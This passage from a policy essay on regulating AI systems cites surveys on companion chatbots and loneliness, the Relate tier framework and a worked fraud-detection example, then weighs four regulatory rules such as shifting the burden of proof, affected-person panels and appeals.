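Most of a companion chatbot's risks fall on the people who choose to use it, many of whom like it. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of 1,000 people who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Users confide in the chatbots and ask for advice on important life issues. Some prefer chatbots to people and would be unhappy to lose them. These answers could be signs of either valued comfort or early dependence.

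Chatbots can also be easier to talk to than professionals. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 young Europeans, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026). This ease is an advantage for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, though it doesn't necessarily make the conversation more helpful.

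Gallup's 2026 survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. But Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions have not generally left young people without friends.

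*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, so it can at least show what came first. It found that chatbots didn't make people less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). This makes a reciprocity grade of 3 harder to justify for the companion chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether the grade should be 1 or 2. An overall result can hide some users who benefit and others who become dependent, and comfort may be worth having even if loneliness doesn't fall.

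Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, cite evidence of both benefit and harm from chatbots. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, participants were lonelier than typical populations but felt well supported by the chatbot. About 3% (some 30 people) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway, but preventing even one death would be a very large benefit. As evidence of harm, the paper cites a family's lawsuit against Character.ai after the death of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbots extensively.

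Pasandi and Pasandi propose a framework called Relate, which assigns tiers according to the relationship that a system creates with its user.

| Tier | Relationship | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool use, with no lasting relationship | Calculator, search engine | Designers' ordinary duties to users |
| 1 | The system learns the user's preferences | Recommendation algorithm, code assistant | Transparency about how it adapts |
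| 2 | The system remembers the user, adapts to their emotions and seems attentive | LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed was sentient | Designers answer for the effects of these features |
| 3 | The company designs the system as a companion for sustained, daily use | Replika, Character.ai | "Graduated moral consideration" |

The companion chatbot would be in Tier 3. An inspector can check for most of the features that put it there, such as memory, a consistent personality and romantic or therapeutic marketing. The company also chose those features, so it could have foreseen that users would become attached.

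It is much less clear what the Tier 3 duty, "graduated moral consideration," requires a company to do. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that current AI systems are conscious. They base the duty on the unequal power between a system designed to create attachment and a user who experiences that attachment as real. One study they cite found that Replika users' mental health got worse when the company changed the chatbot's personality without consulting them. Based on that finding, a more concrete rule could require companies to warn users well before such a change and offer a gradual transition. Regulators should be just as careful, since ordering a company to shut down a chatbot overnight could harm the users they want to protect.

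Relate also can't show whether a relationship is good for the user. Two chatbots with the same features would be in the same tier even if one encouraged its users to see their friends and the other made them feel guilty for leaving. Like Ning and Ding's schemes, Relate would put the tenant-screening score near the bottom, because an applicant has no relationship with it. Relate is most useful for identifying chatbots whose makers should have to study users' dependence on them.

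### Fraud detection and whose benefit counts

Some systems have a good reason for giving little benefit to the people they affect. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to choose which of 100,000 claims to investigate, and 1,000 of the claims are fraudulent. The software flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 honest ones. If each fraud would have cost €5,000, the agency saves €4 million before the cost of the investigations, but 71% of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong.

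The reciprocity grade should depend on how the system affects honest claimants. People who commit fraud lose money, but they had no right to it, so their loss shouldn't lower the grade. Each honest claimant has a 2% chance of an investigation and gains only indirectly, if the savings help keep the benefit funded. A grade of 1 seems about right. Software that blocks suspicious bank card payments would get a higher grade, because the cardholder who suffers a false alarm is also the person it protects from theft.

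The public's gain is a strong reason to allow the benefits software, but whether it should also raise the reciprocity grade is harder to decide. If the €4 million raised the grade, the agency might owe fewer safeguards to the 1,980 honest people, although nothing had improved for them. Many companies, including those that sell screening scores, could also claim a public benefit. An argument for raising the grade is that a rule that ignores the public treats a fraud detector like a product that enriches a single company.

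The reciprocity grade should count only benefits to the people who bear the risk. The public's gain should count separately, in deciding whether to permit the system and which safeguards would defeat its purpose. For example, a benefits agency can't let claimants opt out of fraud checks or tell them exactly what triggers one. It can keep paying them during an investigation, which would also reduce the system's impact.

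When a system saves the public a lot of money, some of the savings can also fund fairer treatment of the people affected. Giving €200 to each person wrongly investigated would cost €396,000, about a tenth of the savings. If an agency says it can't afford this, it is admitting that the public gains much less than it claimed.

### Four possible rules

A regulator could respond to one-sided systems in four ways:

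- presume that they belong in the higher tier
- require the deployer to show that affected people benefit
- let affected people take part in the assessment
- give affected people a right to refuse the system or appeal its results

Under a presumption, a system with an impact grade of at least 3 and a reciprocity grade of at most 1 would be in the top tier until someone produced good evidence for a lower one. Missing evidence would then count against the company, the opposite of how unknown answers are treated in Canada's questionnaire.

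This would burden some useful systems, and a small company may not be able to afford the study needed to move its system out of the top tier. That is a serious drawback, but systems in the top tier can still be used, and a deployer can also leave the tier by making its system less harmful. The benefits agency, for example, could stop suspending payments. The presumption would cover the tenant-screening score but not the chatbot, unless an assessor lowered the chatbot's reciprocity grade to 1.

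Putting the burden on the deployer makes sense because the deployer has records that a regulator lacks, such as how many people a landlord rejected. Small landlords can't run studies, so the company that sells the score would have to run them, using information from its customers.

Whoever runs the study can choose a group or comparison that flatters the system. A screening company could survey only accepted tenants, who are naturally pleased, or compare its score with the decisions of an unusually careless landlord. A regulator can prevent much of this by naming the groups and the comparison in advance and having an outsider check the results. The SafeRent settlement similarly requires independent validation for voucher holders. But a score can predict behaviour accurately without benefiting anyone, so a deployer should have to provide evidence of both accuracy and benefit. For systems like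 fraud detection, the rule also needs an alternative test, under which the deployer must show that the public gains and that no less harmful method would work nearly as well.

Letting the people affected by a system help assess it would be the most direct way to give them standing. For a tenant-screening score, a regulator could pay 20 recent applicants, including some whom landlords rejected, to review the draft grades. They would know things the company might not, such as how long it takes to find another flat.

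Critics could reply that applicants aren't experts, that they have an interest in strict grades, and that 20 people can't represent everyone. But the company has an interest in lenient grades, and nobody proposes to exclude it. The panel could assess severity, benefit and ease of refusal, and leave error rates to technical experts. A greater danger is that nobody listens to the panel. Gaikwad and colleagues note that most efforts to involve people in AI only inform or consult them. The panel should therefore be able to send a grade back to the regulator, which would have to respond to the panel's reasons in writing.

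A right to refuse or appeal helps individuals even when a system is placed in the wrong tier. Refusal works only if there is a reasonable alternative, such as a landlord who will look at rent receipts instead. People also can't be allowed to opt out of fraud checks, so appeals can be used more widely.

Appeals mostly help people who know about them and have time to use them. Suppose a score leads to 100 wrongful refusals. If 40% of those applicants learn about the score, a quarter of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, only five people get the right result. Doubling the share who know about the score would raise that to ten, leaving 90 still wrongly refused. This is a good reason to combine appeals with other safeguards rather than abandon them.

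How well the law protects people affected by an AI system depends on which rights it grants and who can enforce them. Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but says this creates no enforceable right. A 2024 policy required US federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, which makes the appeals harder to use. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

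Appeals can also reveal that a system is in the wrong tier. If applicants win half of their appeals against a screening score, the regulator should check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If many of those are wrong too, the regulator should reassess the score before the next scheduled review.
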